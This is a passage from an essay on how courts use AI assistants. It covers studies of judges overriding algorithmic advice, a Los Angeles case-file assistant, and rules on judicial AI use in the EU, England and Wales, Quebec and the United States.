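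But ignoring a machine's advice isn't always good judgement. In the same study, departures from the tool's recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests that prejudice may have influenced some of those decisions. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant facts it lacked. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a poor indicator of the risk a defendant poses.

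These results may not apply to language models. A judge can easily put aside a risk score, which is a number about one narrow question, but a language model can supply a whole argument. Worledge and colleagues cite evidence that free-form explanations make people rely more on incorrect recommendations, while explanations that help users check the evidence can reduce that reliance.

An assistant built for the Los Angeles court highlights the relevant passages in each case file. In a test with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster per legal requirement than those who did not. The assistant checks requirements such as whether the file includes a sworn declaration. A user can verify these by reading the highlighted page, but no highlighted passage could settle a moral question such as whether a penalty is cruel.

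The assistant might still help with moral questions by giving overworked staff more time for them. But it could also make the law harder to change. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, and if they adopt it, someone would have to update the software to match. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of lock-in is an unsolved problem.

### What courts allow

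The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if courts use it to help them research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. Purely administrative uses, such as anonymising judgments, fall outside this category. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that people must make the final decision. The EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

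In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires judges to use AI only in ways that protect the integrity of the administration of justice. A 2026 position statement, as quoted by Legal Cheek, goes further, saying that AI must not "determine the outcome of a case" or displace a judge's reasoning or discretion, and that judges must verify every output they use.

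Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He said that he already knew the answer and could tell whether the text was acceptable. In a speech quoted in Lee's *Seven key insights*, he called AI "a poor and unsafe tool" for finding an answer that the judge could not recognise as correct. Requiring the judge to be able to recognise a correct answer is sensible for a summary of settled law. The requirement is more demanding for a moral standard, because a judge can tell whether a model has weighed Dana's case acceptably only if she has already weighed it herself.

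Quebec's courts have stricter rules. According to Narcity's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, guidelines from September 2026 allow judges to use generative AI to correct or translate their own text, but not to assess evidence, decide the outcome or draft their reasons.

American practice is looser. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that more than 60 per cent of 112 federal judges surveyed had used an AI tool in their work, and about 22 per cent did so daily or weekly. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and one of the survey's authors, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area he knows well, but only after he has decided the case. In March 2026, the Los Angeles court began a pilot with Learned Hand, a company that says its tool is also used by the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten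 states.

A judge who decides a case before a model drafts the opinion protects the result better than the reasons. If the judge rules for Dana, the borrower, because the clerk hurried Dana, but the model's draft bases the ruling on the size of the penalty, the published reasons won't be the judge's own unless the judge corrects them. Later courts may follow those reasons in cases where nobody hurried the borrower.

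Courts can punish some carelessness of this kind. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking its citations. It would be much harder to show that a judge had signed a moral judgement without checking it. As a safeguard, judges could write down their decision and main reasons before asking for a draft, then compare the draft with their notes before signing.
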